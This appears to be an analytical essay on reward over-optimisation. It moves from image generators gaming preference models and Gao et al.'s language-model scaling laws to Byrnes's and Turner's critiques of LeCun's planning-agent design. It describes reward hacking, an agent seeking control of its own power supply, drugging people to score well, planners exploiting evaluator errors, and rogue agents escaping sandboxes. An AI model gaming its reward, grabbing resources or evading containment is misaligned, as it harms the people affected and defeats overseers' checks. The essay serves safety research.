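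An image can also lose its content when the reward contains no learned errors. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) used "blueness", the average blue value minus the average red and green values, as a reward for FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters. The experiment kept the generator's weights fixed and used the reward gradient to steer each image as it formed, which resembles gradient-based planning more than policy training. Simple steering produced blue images that had lost the artist or the candles named in the prompt. Damping the reward kept the artist and the warm candlelight in a very blue image. Blueness is an exact calculation, so the content was lost because the reward was badly chosen, not because of model exploitation.

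### Penalties and human ratings

The usual remedy is to penalise the fine-tuned generator *p* for departing from the original generator p₀:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p}[\hat r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The optimal distribution is proportional to p₀(x)exp(r̂(x)/β), so the generator still produces lower-scoring images, but less often. Suppose the original generator produces two images equally often, with scores of 1 and 2. At β = 1, the higher-scoring one appears 73 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the lower-scoring one appears about once in 22,000 images, so nearly all the variety is lost.

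A moderate penalty may reduce the reward only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores of sampled images but not the gradient of the reward. Training on a preference model called PickScore raised that score from 22.34 to 23.41 without a penalty and to 23.31 with one. The paper's own adaptive penalty, applied to another method, kept the scores high and made the blank white backgrounds that had come with reward hacking less common.

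Engineers can also weaken the fine-tuning after training. DRaFT trains a small set of added weights, and multiplying these by a number below 1 moves the generator back towards the original. Clark and colleagues found that this reduced overfitting to the reward better than a KL penalty or early stopping. *DeRaDiff* makes a similar correction while the image is forming. It closed 30 percent of the gap between a severely over-optimised generator and a well-regularised one, as measured by a standard comparison of image statistics rather than by human judgement.

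A common check is to score the images with a second preference model that the training did not use. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) shows how this check can fail. The paper used ImageReward as the second model for a fine-tuning method called RAM, and separately measured how much the images for each prompt differed from one another. GenEval and DrawBench are two sets of test prompts.

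| Measure | Before training | After 30 steps | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, GenEval | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.19–1.23 |
| Diversity, GenEval | 0.302 | 0.179 | 0.155–0.168 |
| ImageReward, DrawBench | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Diversity, DrawBench | 0.274 | 0.186 | 0.174–0.201 |

The ImageReward score rose even though diversity fell by almost half on GenEval, because ImageReward scores each image separately. A person shown one image at a time would also miss the loss of diversity, so people need to rate sets of images as well.

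*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports human ratings for a different remedy, Adv-GRPO, which keeps training the reward network during fine-tuning, using reference images as examples of what should score highly. This resembles conservative training. In comparisons with Flow-GRPO, Adv-GRPO won 70 percent on image quality when the reward was PickScore, and 85.3 percent on aesthetics when the reward was the legibility of text in the image. But optimising PickScore still tended to lower image quality, and optimising legibility slightly harmed aesthetics.

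Neither Flow-GRPO nor Adv-GRPO differentiates the reward, so these ratings don't show whether gradients make the problem worse. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes reward hacking to images drifting away from the thin surface of realistic ones, much as designs move away from the data in offline optimisation. The paper has very little human evidence, since its human evaluation used 30 prompts and one of its authors made all the judgements.

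### Why language models are mostly trained without this gradient

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word from a fixed list, at a time. A preference model then scores the finished answer. Tokens are discrete, like the buttons of a video game, so the score has no derivative with respect to the choice of token. Relaxation and the straight-through gradient have the same drawbacks here as they do for buttons, and an answer may require thousands of choices.

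Most training from human preferences therefore uses the Reinforce approach, which needs only the preference model's scores for sampled answers. Another option, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of *n* answers. Like CEM, both can exploit the preference model's errors without using its gradient.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They solved the problem of costly human judgement by letting a large preference model play the part of the human. It labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller preference models, and it also supplied the true reward. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured the distance *d* from the original language model as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the true reward closely followed

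$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty's weight. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls. Best-of-*n* moves slowly along its curve. Choosing from ten answers gives a distance of about 1.2, and choosing from a thousand gives 2.4. Larger preference models and more training data weakened the decline. Because the "human" was itself a network, the experiment couldn't reveal errors that all preference models share.

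In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward network. *GDRO* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's images got worse as the reward rose, according to both user studies and an automated evaluator. In one example, a text-reading program supplied the reward, and the generator earned a perfect score with lettering that dominated the image at the expense of detail and the rest of the prompt.

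### LeCun's proposal for planning agents

Preference models currently train generators, but a planner could also use a learned judgement to choose each action. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general agent that plans in this way in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that follow, and a cost module assigns each state a number that LeCun calls its energy:

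$$C(s)=C_{\text{intrinsic}}(s)+C_{\text{critic}}(s)$$

Engineers write the intrinsic cost in advance, and the agent cannot change it. It covers immediate discomforts such as damage or low battery, and may include social terms such as a low cost when nearby people are joyful. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Since every module is differentiable, the agent can combine gradient-based planning with model-predictive control. For discrete actions, LeCun suggests dynamic programming, which searches for the best sequence of actions without gradients with respect to those actions.

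LeCun argues that such an agent can be safe because its objectives determine what it does. In slides for a Harvard lecture, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). In 2025 he named subservience to humans and empathy as built-in guardrails, along with simpler rules such as not running people over (reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" (quoted in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence*).

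A guardrail is meant to give any plan that breaks it a high cost, so that the agent rejects the plan. But the cost module can only assess the states that the world model predicts. Suppose a guardrail adds a cost of 1,000 if a robot holding a knife comes within a metre of a person. If the world model wrongly predicts that the person will have moved away, the guardrail adds no cost, and the search will tend to favour plans for which the model makes such errors.

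An agent could allow for this if it could identify its unreliable predictions. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. He says this to explain curiosity, where an agent tries an action because its outcome is uncertain and then corrects its model. A safety penalty would use the same estimate to keep the agent away from uncertain actions, so designers would have to decide when to encourage such actions and when to penalize them.

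### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, objected to LeCun's proposal partly because of the drives it lists. If an agent is penalized heavily for an empty battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that give it control over its own power supply will score well. Pain and curiosity raise similar problems. Byrnes argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.

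The other part concerns the social terms. No one knows a formula for human joy or pain, so Byrnes supposes that engineers would ask people to rate video frames, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. He admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind, because the paper has only a few phrases about this. With this design, keeping people permanently drugged, smiling and full of praise might score very well. The reward would then be wrongly specified even if the network predicted the ratings perfectly.

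Byrnes then identifies two places where a learned network must score situations unlike its training data. The frozen network rates scenes that no one labelled, and the critic predicts the cost of plans that no one has tried. In both cases the planner searches for low costs, so it also searches for the network's errors. In one example, an agent discovers that films of happy people get an abnormally good score when they contain certain textures, so it makes such films to watch.

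LeCun's cost module receives states from the perception module instead of raw video, which might keep meaningless textures from reaching it. The world model experiments make this less reassuring, because latent states can also be changed adversarially. If the perception module keeps learning, the frozen network may also receive states whose meaning has changed since it was trained.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. But acting on an error corrects it only if the network can learn from the bad outcome it failed to predict. A frozen network can't, so an exploited error would remain until engineers replaced the network.

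*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by suggesting changes to the architecture. A more general defence is that LeCun wrote a position paper and left most of the details open. Byrnes answers that the agent's motives are a different kind of detail, and that research on such agents should stop until someone knows how to specify those motives.

LeCun's recent public comments are more relaxed. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he blamed incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view of the larger risk. Better containment would limit the damage an agent can do, but it wouldn't stop a planner from exploiting errors in its cost module.

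### Turner's argument against searching for the highest rating

Byrnes asks for a better cost function, but Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker in 2022, argued that no evaluator would be good enough if the agent's only aim is to find the plan the evaluator rates highest. He assumes that a learned or human evaluator will overrate some plans, and that a sufficiently capable search through a rich enough set of plans will find them. The agent would then choose a plan for its high rating, even if the plan did poorly on what the evaluator was supposed to measure. Turner expects this even for simple goals such as producing diamonds, so he attributes the problem to the agent's design rather than to the complexity of human values.

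He illustrates the point with two children. One values hard work and good behaviour, while the other wants only to do what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and chooses his actions using a mental model of her ratings. At first they behave alike. As the second child becomes more capable, he finds flaws in that model, and eventually finds plans that score extremely highly under it but have nothing to do with working hard.

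One possible remedy is to improve the evaluator along with the agent, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. Turner replies that this advantage may disappear when the agent designs its plans to get past the check. Another remedy is to choose at random among the plans in some ordinary collection that score above a threshold, so that the agent rarely picks an extreme one. Turner asks where the collection would come from and how high to set the threshold. For its robots, CriticJEPA uses proposals that imitate recorded behaviour as the collection, but there are no recordings of plans that nobody has tried.

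The experiments with planners support a weaker conclusion than Turner's. The same world model that misled a long gradient search helped CriticJEPA choose among familiar proposals. Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse varies in severity and is mild for a person choosing between a few research projects. His strong conclusion applies to highly capable agents with a very wide choice of plans, and none of these experiments tested such agents.

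His alternative is an agent like the first child, which values the outcome itself. Such an agent could still mispredict which plans lead to that outcome, but Turner argues that it would have no reason to look for plans that exploit those errors. He doesn't object to using an evaluator during training to give the agent these values. The image generators show a difficulty with this, because they don't search for high scores when they produce an image, but training them for high scores still left them with the preference model's faults.
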